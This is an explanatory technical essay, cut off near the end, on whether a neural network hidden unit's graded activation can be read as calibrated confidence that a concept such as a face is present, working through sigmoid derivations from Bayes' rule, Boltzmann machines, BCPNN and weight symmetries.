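# Can a hidden unit's activation be read as confidence that a concept is present?

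## Units, activations and three readings of a partial response

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and sends that on. Researchers often find units in trained networks that respond more to one kind of input, such as pictures of faces, than to others, and they call such a unit a detector. In most networks, a detector's activation varies by degrees, although the name suggests a yes-or-no answer. Its activation for a picture might be 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people commonly describe as 70 per cent confidence that a face is present.

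A hidden unit's activation may represent confidence that a concept is present, but a value between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability. People who build and study networks have used such values to represent several other things. Interpretation is hardest for hidden units, because nobody has specified what their values should mean. For example, suppose a hidden unit in an image-recognition network outputs 0.7 for a photograph in which a blurred shape at the back of a room may or may not be a face.

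### How the unit arrives at 0.7

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* divides units into input units, which receive the data; output units, which hold the result; and hidden units, which lie between them. One of its illustrations is a network that tells male faces from female ones. It might have an input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units, one for each answer. Training compares the output units' values with the label on each picture and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. The labels give target values only for the output units. The face unit in the example is a hidden unit, so its activation of 0.7 was never compared with a label.

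According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, one unit's influence on another equals the sending unit's activation times the weight of the connection. For example, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up, and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit adds up the influences of all its senders. Most networks then add a constant, the bias, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate regardless of the input. The total is called the weighted input and is usually written *z*.

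Suppose that the face unit receives connections from three units in the layer before it. One responds to eye-like shapes and has an activation of 0.9, one responds to mouth-like shapes and stands at 0.5, and one responds to foliage and stands at 0.4. If the weights are 2, 1.5 and −1, and the bias is −1.3, then

*z* = (2 × 0.9) + (1.5 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.4) − 1.3 = 0.85

An activation function turns this total into the unit's output. The oldest is the step function, which outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. With a threshold of 0.65, to take the Internet Encyclopedia's own figures, a net input of 0.7 gives 1 and a net input of 0.2 gives 0. (A bias of −0.65 and a threshold of zero would do the same work.) The sigmoid, or logistic function, replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve:

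sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Many later networks use the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which outputs the weighted input unchanged if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Weighted input *z* | Step (1 if *z* is above 0) | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 |

The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, and it flattens towards both ends. Raising the weighted input from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the output, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. The ReLU has no upper limit, so a weighted input of 7 gives an activation of 7, which cannot be a probability.

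The designer chooses the activation function, and the size of the activation depends on that choice. Even S-shaped functions differ. The one drawn in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns a net input of 0.7 into an activation of about 0.9, whereas the standard logistic function turns it into 0.67. Two units could therefore add up the same evidence from the same sending units and still have different activations, and anyone who read both as percentages of confidence would have to explain the difference.

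### All-or-none neurons and propositions

Researchers have read a unit's state as a statement about something since the field began. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, introduced the practice in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark of cybernetics, as Abraham observes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*. McCulloch and Pitts started from the fact that a nerve cell at any moment either fires or does not. They assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its synapses are excited within a brief period, unless an inhibitory synapse is active.

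A two-valued state can serve as a truth value. McCulloch and Pitts treated the response of each neuron as equivalent to "a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus", meaning the statement that an input sufficient to fire the neuron has occurred. Connections between neurons then correspond to logical relations between statements. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, representing A and B, fires exactly when "A and B" is true if it needs both inputs to reach its threshold, and exactly when "A or B" is true if either input is enough. The psychologist Michael Dawson, in LibreTexts' *What Do Output Unit Activities Represent?*, notes that McCulloch and Pitts could design neurons for 14 of the 16 basic functions of two-valued logic.

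If a cold object touches the skin for a moment and is then removed, a person feels heat; if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts built a small net that behaves in the same way. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. Whenever the heat neuron fires, one of its two receptor conditions has been met, but after a brief cold touch nothing hot is touching the skin. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that the match between perception and the external world depends on how the net is wired. A face unit's activation is ambiguous in the same way, because it follows strictly from the activity of the units before it and only loosely, through them, from the presence of a face.

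For all-or-none neurons, the interpretation is at least complete, since every state is either true or false. Smooth activation functions became standard for reasons related to learning rather than meaning. Backpropagation, the training rule that made networks with hidden units practical in the 1980s, calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error at the output. A step function is flat everywhere except at its threshold, so a small change usually leaves the error the same, and the rule can't determine how to adjust the weight. A sigmoid avoids this problem because it has a slope at every point, but it also produces a continuous range of values between "true" and "false", for which no one had supplied an interpretation.

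One response was to keep treating units as on or off and ignore the values in between. Dawson's LibreTexts chapter describes the logistic function as a continuous approximation of the step, and reports that users of his laboratory's software typically count a unit as "on" at 0.9 or above and "off" at 0.1 or below. The convention suits an output unit that training has driven close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't classify the face unit's 0.7. A standard sigmoid unit needs a weighted input of about 2.2 to count as on and about −2.2 to count as off, so every row in the table above falls between the two.

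### Firing rate, confidence and amount

Dawson writes that continuous values permit "more flexible kinds of interpretation", and he lists three. The activation might model how often a real neuron fires, represent a degree of confidence that a detected feature is present, or represent the amount of the feature that is present. For confidence and amount, he cites *Directions in Connectionist Research: Tractable Computations without Syntactically Structured Representations*, a 1997 paper in *Metaphilosophy* by Jonathan Waskan and William Bechtel, philosophers of cognitive science.

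The firing-rate reading differs from the other two because it is about what the unit corresponds to in a brain. Each impulse of a biological neuron is all-or-none, but the neuron can send few or many of them in a second, so 0.7 might stand for 70 impulses a second in a cell that manages at most 100. That firing rate could in turn indicate a probability or a quantity in the world, so this reading does not really compete with confidence or amount. It also has little application to an image-recognition network that nobody built as a model of the brain.

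The confidence and amount readings compete because both concern how the activation relates to the photograph. If 0.7 is read as confidence, a face is probably there but may not be. Read as amount, it means that a good deal of a face is there. On that reading, a face half covered by a scarf could produce a middling value even when nobody would doubt that it was a face. Dawson favours the confidence reading and supports it with a proof that the output of a trained perceptron (a network without hidden units) settles at a conditional probability.

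The list is not exhaustive either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that activations can encode "countless other sorts of information" besides truth values. The designer of a hand-wired network can choose what each unit encodes, but nobody makes that choice for the hidden units of a trained network, so whether one of them encodes confidence is an empirical question about that unit.

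### What the confidence reading claims

*The Interactive Activation and Competition Mechanism*, a set of course notes from the University of Queensland, states the confidence reading most plainly. It suggests that students think of each unit's activation as the "degree of belief" in a hypothesis or in the existence of a feature. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a unit responds strongly to faces.

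An activation can be read as confidence only if there is a definite statement for the confidence to be about, one that is true or false of every picture. "There is a face" is ambiguous, because it could include or exclude a cartoon, a mask, a dog or the front of a car. A unit might be tracking "a human face appears somewhere in the picture" or "two dark patches sit above a third", and the same photograph can make one of these nearly certain and the other doubtful. Unless the statement is specified, a confidence of 70 per cent has no definite meaning. For some hidden units, no such statement may exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Analysis of its hidden units found no unit for vowels and none for consonants. The network had developed a characteristic pattern of activity for each, spread across all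 the hidden units, and the activation of a single unit did not by itself indicate either.

The number must also behave as the probability of that statement. It has to lie between 0 and 1, and if "there is a face" gets 0.7, then "there is no face" must get 0.3. Most importantly, it should match frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the pictures for which the unit outputs 0.7 contain a face. Values that do this are called calibrated. A sigmoid guarantees only the range. If a designer squares every activation of a calibrated unit, the new values still lie between 0 and 1 and rank the pictures in the same order, but the pictures that scored 0.7 now score 0.49, and 70 per cent of them still contain faces.

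Activations in the kind of network that the Queensland notes describe can be called beliefs only loosely. *Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) describes a well-known example, a memory network that stores the age, education, occupation and other details of the members of two fictional gangs. It has one hidden unit for each gang member, with connections that its designer set by hand. Activations start at −0.10 and can range from −0.20 to 1.00. When Bechtel and Abrahamsen gave the network a slightly wrong description of a member called George, the most active hidden units were those for George and Jim, both at 0.31, followed by Al at 0.30. These activations show which stored people fit the description best. They are not the probabilities that each is the right man, because the update rules do not make the values of rival candidates add up to one and the scale extends below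 zero.

Lastly, the confidence reading requires the rest of the network to use the activation as a probability. Someone with records of barometer readings and rainfall can work out the chance of rain at each reading, but the height of the mercury measures air pressure. A researcher with enough labelled pictures could likewise attach a probability to any activation of the face unit, including a ReLU activation of 7, but this would only show how much an observer can learn from the unit. Calling the activation the network's own confidence implies that the units receiving it respond appropriately to uncertain evidence. A 0.7 would count for less than a 0.95 because the face is less likely to be there, and strong evidence from elsewhere could outweigh it. The University of Queensland notes extend the idea of belief to connections in this way, treating a weight as a measure of how strongly belief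 in one hypothesis implies belief in another. The weight from the face unit to a "person" unit would then express how strongly a face implies a person, and 0.7 times that weight would be the support that a probable face gives to that conclusion.

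## When a sigmoid unit computes the probability that a face is present

With the right weights and bias, a sigmoid unit outputs exactly the probability that a face is present, given the signals that reach it. A short proof from Bayes' rule shows this and gives the value of every weight, but it relies on an assumption that real images seldom meet.

### From Bayes' rule to the sigmoid

Take a unit with one incoming signal, which comes on for eye-like shapes and is otherwise off. Before the signal arrives, the best available probability of a face is the base rate, the share of pictures that contain one. Bayes' rule gives the probability once the signal is on:

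P(face | signal) = P(face) × P(signal | face) / [P(face) × P(signal | face) + P(no face) × P(signal | no face)]

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the share of all pictures that both contain a face and turn the signal on. The denominator is the share of all pictures that turn the signal on, with or without a face. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of pictures with the signal on that contain a face.

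The rule becomes simpler when it uses odds, meaning the probability of a face divided by the probability of no face. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form,

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × P(signal | face) / P(signal | no face)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal comes on when there is a face than when there is none. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

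log odds after the signal = log odds before the signal + log likelihood ratio

The last step is to convert the log odds back into a probability. If the log odds are *L*, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^*L*, and solving for *p* gives the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*L*). So if a sigmoid unit's weighted input equals the log odds of a face, its output equals the probability of a face.

Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, carried out this rearrangement for the units of a proposed vision system. Designers had already adopted the logistic function for other reasons. As far as the psychologist James McClelland knows, Hinton and Sejnowski were the first to link it to probability (McClelland, 2013, *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*). Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, traces the older practice of adding log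 odds to Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and I. J. Good used it during the Second World War to combine independent pieces of evidence about the Enigma cipher.

With several independent signals, each one adds its own log likelihood ratio. A layer of a neural network can do this sum, as *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out, because a weighted input is also a constant plus one term for each sender. However, a signal that stays off is evidence too. If most faces turn the eye signal on, its silence counts against a face, yet a silent sender has an activation of 0, and 0 times any weight is 0. The solution is to charge for every absence in advance, in the bias, and to let each weight refund the charge when its signal comes on:

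bias = ln[P(face) / P(no face)] + the sum, over all signals, of ln[P(off | face) / P(off | no face)]

weight = ln[P(on | face) / P(on | no face)] − ln[P(off | face) / P(off | no face)]

### A unit with an eye signal and a mouth signal

In an invented collection of pictures, one in ten contains a face. An eye signal comes on in 80% of the pictures with faces and 10% of the others, and a mouth signal comes on in 70% of the pictures with faces and 14% of the others. The prior log odds of a face are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20.

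| Signal | Log likelihood ratio when on | Log likelihood ratio when off | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 | ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 | 3.58 |
| Mouth | ln(0.7/0.14) = 1.61 | ln(0.3/0.86) = −1.05 | 2.66 |

The bias is −2.20 − 1.50 − 1.05 = −4.75. If both signals are on, the weighted input is −4.75 + 3.58 + 2.66 = 1.49, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.82. Counting the faces among 10,000 such pictures confirms the result.

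| Signals on | Weighted input | Output | Pictures with a face | Pictures without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.49 | 0.82 | 560 | 126 |
| Eyes alone | −1.17 | 0.24 | 240 | 774 |
| Mouth alone | −2.09 | 0.11 | 140 | 1,134 |
| Neither | −4.75 | 0.009 | 60 | 6,966 |

Of the 686 pictures that turn on both signals, 560 (82 per cent) contain a face, which matches the unit's activation. The activation also matches the share of pictures with faces in the other rows, so the unit is perfectly calibrated. The eye signal is eight times as common in pictures with faces as in those without, but without the mouth signal it raises the probability only to 0.24, because faces are rare in the collection and the absence of the mouth signal makes a face less likely.

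Whether the unit's output matches the correct probability depends on how common faces are in the collection. If half the pictures contain faces, the same unit still outputs 0.82 when both signals are present, although the correct figure is now 0.98. For eyes alone it outputs 0.24, where 0.74 would be correct. The weights are still right, but the bias reflects the old base rate and should be 2.20 higher. Similarly, McClelland writes that many illusions in human vision may come from estimates that suit the everyday world but fail under an experimenter's conditions.

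A second problem arises when a scarf covers the mouth. The eye signal alone justifies a probability of 0.47, but the unit outputs 0.24 because the mouth signal is off, which counts as evidence that there is no mouth. An input that can only be 0 or 1 can't distinguish a hidden mouth from an absent one. McClelland solves this by giving each feature two input units, one for "present" and one for "absent", and leaving both off when the feature is out of view.

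For any weights and bias, we can invent a collection of pictures whose base rate and signal frequencies make those numbers correct. This includes the face unit's weights of 2, 1.5 and −1 and its bias of −1.3. But the unit's activation can be read as confidence that a face is present only if its weights and bias are correct for the pictures the network actually receives.

### Evidence that overlaps

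Hinton and Sejnowski started from a simpler formula, in which each weight is only the log likelihood ratio for a signal that is on, and they listed its problems. Signals that are off have no effect under this formula, a problem the corrected bias fixes. The formula also gives two units that influence each other a different weight in each direction. In the example, the weight from the eye signal to the face unit would be 2.08 and the weight back would be 2.97, but their network needed the two to be equal. The correction fixes this too, because the combined weight is 3.58 in both directions. The hardest problem they listed was that the formula assumes independent evidence.

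More exactly, the signals must be conditionally independent given whether a face is present. Among pictures with faces, the mouth signal must come on equally often whether or not the eye signal is on, and the same must hold among pictures without faces. The two signals may still tend to occur together across the whole collection, since faces produce both.

Suppose the unit gains a second eye signal that copies the first. A designer who counts it as new evidence gives it a weight of 3.58 and lowers the bias by another 1.50. When all the signals are on, the weighted input rises from 1.49 to 3.57 and the output from 0.82 to 0.97. But the copy adds no information, and a face is still present in 560 of the 686 pictures that turn on all the signals, or 0.82 of them. The error is worse for eyes without a mouth, where the output rises from 0.24 to 0.71 and changes a probable "no" to a probable "yes".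 Neighbouring units in an image network often receive many of the same pixels, so partial copies are likely to be common.

Hinton and Sejnowski called the independence assumption "hard to justify" and thought it a poor approximation where many hypotheses depend on one another. They proposed learning all the weights together to find the set that best approximates the correct probabilities overall, instead of calculating each weight from its own pair of frequencies. This fully corrects for the copied signal. If each copy gets half the original eye weight, 1.79, and the bias returns to −4.75, the output is 0.82 again. But a weight then no longer measures the strength of one piece of evidence, because its best value depends on all the other weights. The example also doesn't establish whether ordinary training finds such weights for a hidden unit.

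If the signals depend on each other in certain ways, no choice of weights lets a single unit give the right probability for every combination of signals. Suppose that 450 of the 9,000 pictures without faces now turn on both signals, instead of 126, because they show the fronts of cars with eye-like headlamps and mouth-like grilles, while each signal's overall frequency stays the same. The formulas then give the same weights, and the unit still outputs 0.82 when both signals are on, but only 560 of the 1,010 pictures that turn on both contain a face, or 55 per cent. The unit has three adjustable numbers, a bias and two weights, but four combinations of signals to get right. If those numbers are set correctly for the other three combinations, the unit outputs 0.92 when both signals are on.

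An extra input that is on only when both signals are on, with a weight of −2.20, would make all four outputs correct. *Breast Cancer Diagnosis by Higher-Order Probabilistic Perceptrons* (2019) gives the general result that a network connecting inputs directly to outputs can match Bayes' rule in every case only if it has such terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs. Hidden units can supply these terms by responding to combinations of inputs. McClelland concedes that conditional independence is "unlikely to be exactly correct" and suggests treating strongly correlated elements as one, adding that features may be such clusters.

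Feedback produces another kind of double counting. In the interactive activation model of reading, which McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981, letter units excite word units, which excite their letter units in return. A letter unit can then receive its own evidence back as if it were independent support. In 1982, the computer scientist Judea Pearl described a correct procedure, which divides each unit's own contribution out of the feedback it receives.

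The 1981 model had a more basic fault, because even without feedback it lacked what McClelland calls logistic additivity. If two sources of evidence are conditionally independent, each should shift the log odds by the same amount regardless of the other. In the face example, the eye signal raises the probability from 0.009 to 0.24 without a mouth and from 0.11 to 0.82 with one, and both are shifts of 3.58 in log odds. People also showed this pattern in an experiment by Endel Tulving and colleagues, in which participants identified words shown for at most 120 milliseconds after four or eight words of context. When John Morton replotted the results on a log-odds scale, context and viewing time had additive effects. The 1981 model did not reproduce this because its activations had passed through other non-linear steps before they determined a response. The University of Queensland's notes, which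 call an activation a degree of belief, describe a network of the same family.

### A unit that is on two thirds of the time

A unit can also represent a probability by how often it outputs 1. Hinton and Sejnowski proposed units with only two states, true (1) and false (0). If a hypothesis has a probability of two thirds, its unit is true two thirds of the time. The sigmoid gives the probability that the unit will be true at a particular moment.

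A receiving unit gets much less information from such a sender than from one that outputs 0.67. An observer needs a good part of a second to distinguish a unit that is true 100 times a second from one that is true 90 times, because the expected difference in a tenth of a second is a single event. Hinton and Sejnowski replied that the receiver often does not need the number. If unit B copies unit A's state, B's probability immediately equals A's. If unit C is true whenever A or B is, its probability is automatically that of "A or B".

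The two schemes also differ in what they can represent. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people see as a cube in either of two orientations, and each orientation involves a set of hypotheses about which edges are in front. A network of two-state units can settle into one complete set and occasionally flip to the other. A network of graded units gives every hypothesis 0.5, so it loses the information about which hypotheses belong together. In McClelland's example, fragments of print fit F or H, then E or O, then W or X, and the words that fit are FEW, FOX, HEX and HOW. Each letter has a probability of one half. Choosing each letter separately gives a string outside this list, such as HOX, half of the time, although the fragments certainly came from a word.

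Graded units and random two-state units can differ little when a network judges a single proposition. *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks* (Hopfield, 1987) compared three-layer networks of each kind. Their learning rules became nearly identical when the network judged one proposition and spread the relevant information over more than about ten middle units. With several propositions, only the two-state network could represent how the answers depended on one another. A value of 0.67 may therefore adequately summarize whether a face is present, but not whether the face, the hat and the shoulders belong to the same person.

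### Boltzmann machines and hypotheses without names

Hinton and Sejnowski's network became known as the Boltzmann machine. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, describe a unit that is on as one whose "elemental hypothesis" the system currently accepts. Each overall state of the network has an energy, which is high when many of the accepted hypotheses conflict. Turning a unit on lowers the energy by an amount equal to its weighted input *z*, and the unit comes on with probability

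*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

*T* is the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. Randomness lets the network occasionally move to a worse state, which keeps it from getting stuck in a mediocre interpretation. The formula agrees with Bayes' rule when *T* is 1. At that temperature, the eye-and-mouth unit comes on with probability 0.82 when both its signals are present. With the same weights and evidence, the probability is 0.59 when *T* is 4 and above 0.99 when *T* is 0.25.

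The network learns by measuring how often each pair of units is on together, first while the environment fixes the states of the visible units and then while the network runs freely. The weight between the two units goes up if the first frequency is higher and down if it is lower. Repeating this makes the patterns the network generates by itself resemble those in its environment. The rule also applies to hidden units, although the environment never sets their states.

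Ackley and colleagues trained a network with two groups of four visible units, connected to each other only through two hidden units. In each of four cases, only one unit was on in the first group, and only the corresponding unit was on in the second. The hidden units had to learn a different combination of on and off for each case, and they did so in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles. One hidden unit might then be on for cases 1 and 3 and off for 2 and 4. It represents the proposition "the case is 1 or 3", but nobody chose that pairing, and another run could produce a different one. Ackley and colleagues asked how the hypotheses that hidden units represent relate to "the kinds of concepts for which we have words".

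A hidden unit's activation can be the probability of something other than a face. The clearest example is the restricted Boltzmann machine, in which hidden units connect only to visible ones. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the probability that a hidden unit is on therefore depends only on the visible units, not on the other hidden ones. A sigmoid of the unit's weighted input gives that probability exactly for any weights, even random ones. But this is the probability that the unit is on in the network's own model of the data. It is also the probability that a face is present only if the unit is on exactly when a face is present.

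In a sigmoid belief network, the states of one layer of random binary units set the probabilities for the next. Smirnov (2026) proves in *Deep belief networks are exact* that such networks, with finite weights, can exactly reproduce any distribution over a set of binary variables that gives every combination a nonzero probability. The limits on a single unit in the car example therefore don't apply to these networks, but the theorem concerns the distribution of the visible units and doesn't establish what the hidden units mean.

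Coppola makes a similar claim about transformers, the networks behind current language models. He gives a computer-checked proof that any transformer with sigmoid units, whatever its weights, performs belief propagation, a standard method of passing probabilities between connected propositions. He derives the network of propositions from the weights, and describes the proof as "definitional". Because the result holds even for random weights, it cannot show that a unit's value matches the frequency of faces. Coppola's stronger theorem does concern correct probabilities, but it has stricter conditions. Exact answers on a stated set of propositions require particular weights, and belief propagation guarantees them only if no proposition can influence another by two routes, which would count evidence twice.

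*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a sigmoid for language models in another way. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many hidden units, that a logistic classifier can detect the concept from the hidden activity, and that different concepts' directions barely overlap. Under these assumptions, the strength of a concept's direction in the hidden activity behaves like log odds, so it must be rescaled, shifted and passed through a sigmoid to give the concept's approximate probability.

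### A network built so that activations are confidences

In 1989, Anders Lansner and Örjan Ekeberg introduced a neural network designed so that a unit's activity could be read as confidence. It became the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN). In *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024) describe a recent version with one hidden layer and call the interpretation of a unit's activity as probability, or confidence, "a key property of the BCPNN model".

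Each group of units in the network stands for an attribute, such as the orientation of an edge, and each unit in the group stands for one possible value. The softmax function raises e to the power of each unit's weighted input and divides the result by the sum of these results across the group, so the group's activations add up to one. If a group has only two units, each unit's activation equals the sigmoid of its own input minus the other's. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example, the activations of the gang-member units did not have to add up to one.

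The weights come from counting. The network keeps running averages of how often each unit is active and how often each pair is active together, and it calculates

bias of unit *j* = ln *p*(*j*)

weight from *i* to *j* = ln[*p*(*i* and *j*) / (*p*(*i*) × *p*(*j*))]

The weight is positive if the two units are active together more often than they would be by chance, and negative if less often. For the invented pictures, the formula gives a weight of 1.55 from "eye signal on" to a "face" unit and −0.53 to a "no face" unit. The difference is 2.08, the log likelihood ratio from before. When both signals are on, the "face" unit again has an activation of 0.82. The method's simplicity appeals to engineers, and *Embedded FPGA Acceleration of Brain-Like Neural Networks* (2025) implements it on reconfigurable chips.

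Counting pairs can count the same evidence twice, which Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to avoid. *Brain-like approaches to unsupervised learning of hidden representations* (2020) derives the BCPNN weights by adding one term for each input to the log prior, which is valid only if the inputs are conditionally independent. A copied eye signal would therefore raise the output to 0.97 here as well. The 2024 version also replaces less informative connections with more informative ones, but it scores each connection without considering what the others already convey, so a copy of a useful signal scores as well as the original.

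The hidden units in that version learn without labels. Their weights are set by running averages that include their own activity, and Ravichandran and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to a standard statistical method for sorting data into categories not specified in advance. The method alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each category and updating the descriptions of the categories. A hidden activation of 0.7 therefore estimates a 0.7 probability that the picture belongs to a category formed during learning, which may or may not consist of faces. Ravichandran and colleagues needed labels to train a separate linear classifier on the hidden activations, which they used to identify the digits and objects in their test images.

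## Why training fixes the meaning of output units but not of hidden units

The weights in the eye-and-mouth example came from counted frequencies, but ordinary training only adjusts the weights to reduce the error at the output. If an output unit has yes-or-no labels, training still moves its activation towards the correct probability, which can be proved in a few lines. The proof relies on the unit having a label, so it does not cover hidden units.

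### How yes-or-no labels lead to a probability

Suppose that ten training pictures send exactly the same signals to an output unit, and that seven of them contain a face. The label is 1 for those seven and 0 for the other three. Identical signals produce identical outputs, so the unit must give one value, *o*, for all ten. Dawson's LibreTexts chapter works out the best value for a perceptron. If *a* of the examples have the label 1 and *b* have the label 0, the total squared error is

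*E* = *a*(1 − *o*)² + *b* × *o*²

The error is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2*a*(1 − *o*) + 2*b* × *o* = 0, which gives *o* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

For the ten pictures, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest total squared error, 2.1. The error is 2.5 at either 0.5 or 0.9. An output of 1 would be exactly right for seven of the pictures, but its total error is higher, at 3, because squaring gives large mistakes more weight than small ones.

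Dawson and colleagues also tested this by training a perceptron with a logistic output unit on four cues, which they "rewarded" (labelled 1) on 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of their presentations. Each epoch presented every cue ten times in random order. After a small number of epochs, the output for each cue equalled the share of its presentations that were rewarded. After 300 epochs they swapped the percentages, 20 with 80 and 40 with 60, and the outputs quickly adjusted. Every label was either 0 or 1, so the intermediate outputs came from conflicting labels for the same cue.

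Real pictures hardly ever repeat exactly, and most networks have hidden layers. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave a proof that covers these cases. Let *p* be the probability that the label is 1, given the input, and let *y* be the network's output. Then

average squared error = (*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term depends on how mixed the labels are for inputs of that kind, and the weights don't affect it. Training can reduce only the first term, which is zero when *y* equals *p*. Many networks use the cross-entropy error instead, which is −ln *y* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *y*) when the label is 0. Its average is also smallest when *y* equals *p*.

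An output unit's value becomes a probability because of the 0/1 labels and the error measure. The proof does not use the sigmoid, and Richard and Lippmann obtained good probability estimates for common inputs from two other types of network whose outputs had no fixed limits.

The result also shows that the probability is of the label being 1, for inputs drawn in the same way as the training data. If the people who labelled the pictures counted cartoon faces as faces, the probability covers cartoon faces too.

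### When the output falls short of the probability

The proof applies at the lowest possible error, which a real network may not reach. Richard and Lippmann list three conditions: enough training data, a network complex enough to represent the probabilities, and training data with the right base rates. Training must also find good weights. In their simulations, this required carefully choosing the step size, which is how much each update changes the weights.

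They tested the conditions on problems for which they knew the correct probabilities. In one, the input was a single number, and each of two classes produced numbers clustered around two values. With 4,000 examples of each class and 24 hidden units, the output was close to the correct probability wherever examples were plentiful. The estimates got worse when they cut the examples to 3,000 and then 1,000 per class, or the hidden units to 12 and then 4.

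Xie (2024), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, repeated the exercise with current methods. When the two classes were bell curves of equal width centred on 0 and 3, the output nearly matched the correct probability after 100 updates. Xie then doubled the width of the first curve. This made the wider class more probable at both extremes, so its probability should fall and then rise as the input increases. After 10,000 updates, the network had learned the fall but still deviated clearly from the rise, probably because very few examples came from that region. An output of 0.7 is therefore less trustworthy for an unusual picture than for a common kind of picture.

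A wrong base rate is easier to fix. Richard and Lippmann divide each class's output by its base rate in training and multiply it by the correct one. For the eye-and-mouth unit, doing this and then rescaling so that "face" and "no face" add up to one raises the output from 0.82 to 0.98, the correct value when half the pictures contain faces.

They also criticise the habit of treating any output far from 0 and 1 as a sign of too little training. If seven in ten pictures of a certain kind contain a face, more training should keep the output for them at 0.7.

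### The argument against hidden units

A hidden sigmoid unit does the same arithmetic as an output unit, and the same training procedure sets its weights, but no label specifies its value. This is one of two premises in the argument against extending the result to hidden units. The formula above measures the distance between *y* and *p*, and the error contains no such term for a hidden face unit. Changing the unit's activation affects the error only by changing the outputs.

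The other premise is that different hidden values can give the same outputs. If two networks have identical outputs for every input, they have identical errors, so the error can't favour the one whose hidden values are probabilities. The simplest case is a flip. If all the incoming weights of a sigmoid unit and its bias change sign, its weighted input changes from *z* to −*z* and its activation from *h* to 1 − *h*. A unit at 0.8 drops to 0.2. Suppose that its outgoing weight was 3 and the next unit's bias was −1. Changing the weight to −3 and the bias to 2 cancels the effect:

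(3 × 0.8) − 1 = 1.4 and (−3 × 0.2) + 2 = 1.4

The two versions agree for every picture, since 3*h* − 1 always equals −3(1 − *h*) + 2.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its activation by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect on the rest of the network. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists this rescaling among the standard ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. Any positive factor works, so the same unit could give 0.7, 7 or 700 for the same picture. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which favours some scales over others, but the penalty does not depend on how often faces occur.

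A sigmoid unit can also pass on a quantity that isn't a probability. Near *z* = 0, the curve is almost straight, and the activation is roughly 0.5 + *z*/4. If a unit receives a picture's brightness, scaled from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), through a weight of 0.1, its activation varies only between 0.475 and 0.525. A receiving unit with a weight of 40 and a bias of −20 recovers the brightness almost perfectly. If the incoming weight is 0.2 instead, an outgoing weight of 20 and a bias of −10 do nearly as well.

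| Hidden unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Next unit's bias | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.8 | 3 | −1 | 1.4 |
| The same unit, flipped | 0.2 | −3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| ReLU | 0.7 | 3 | −1 | 1.1 |
| The same unit, rescaled | 7 | 0.3 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Sigmoid passing on a brightness of 1 | 0.525 | 40 | −20 | 1.00 |
| The same, with twice the incoming weight | 0.550 | 20 | −10 | 1.00 |

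The picture is as bright as the scale allows, but someone who read the 0.525 as a confidence would conclude that the network was almost completely undecided about something.

### How much freedom sigmoid units really have

The flip is weaker evidence than it looks, because it changes which statement the number is about, but the number is still a probability. If a unit's activation is the probability that a face is present, the flipped unit's activation is the probability that no face is present, so an activation of 0.2 in the flipped unit means 20% confidence that there is no face. An observer must therefore find out the unit's direction before reading its activation.

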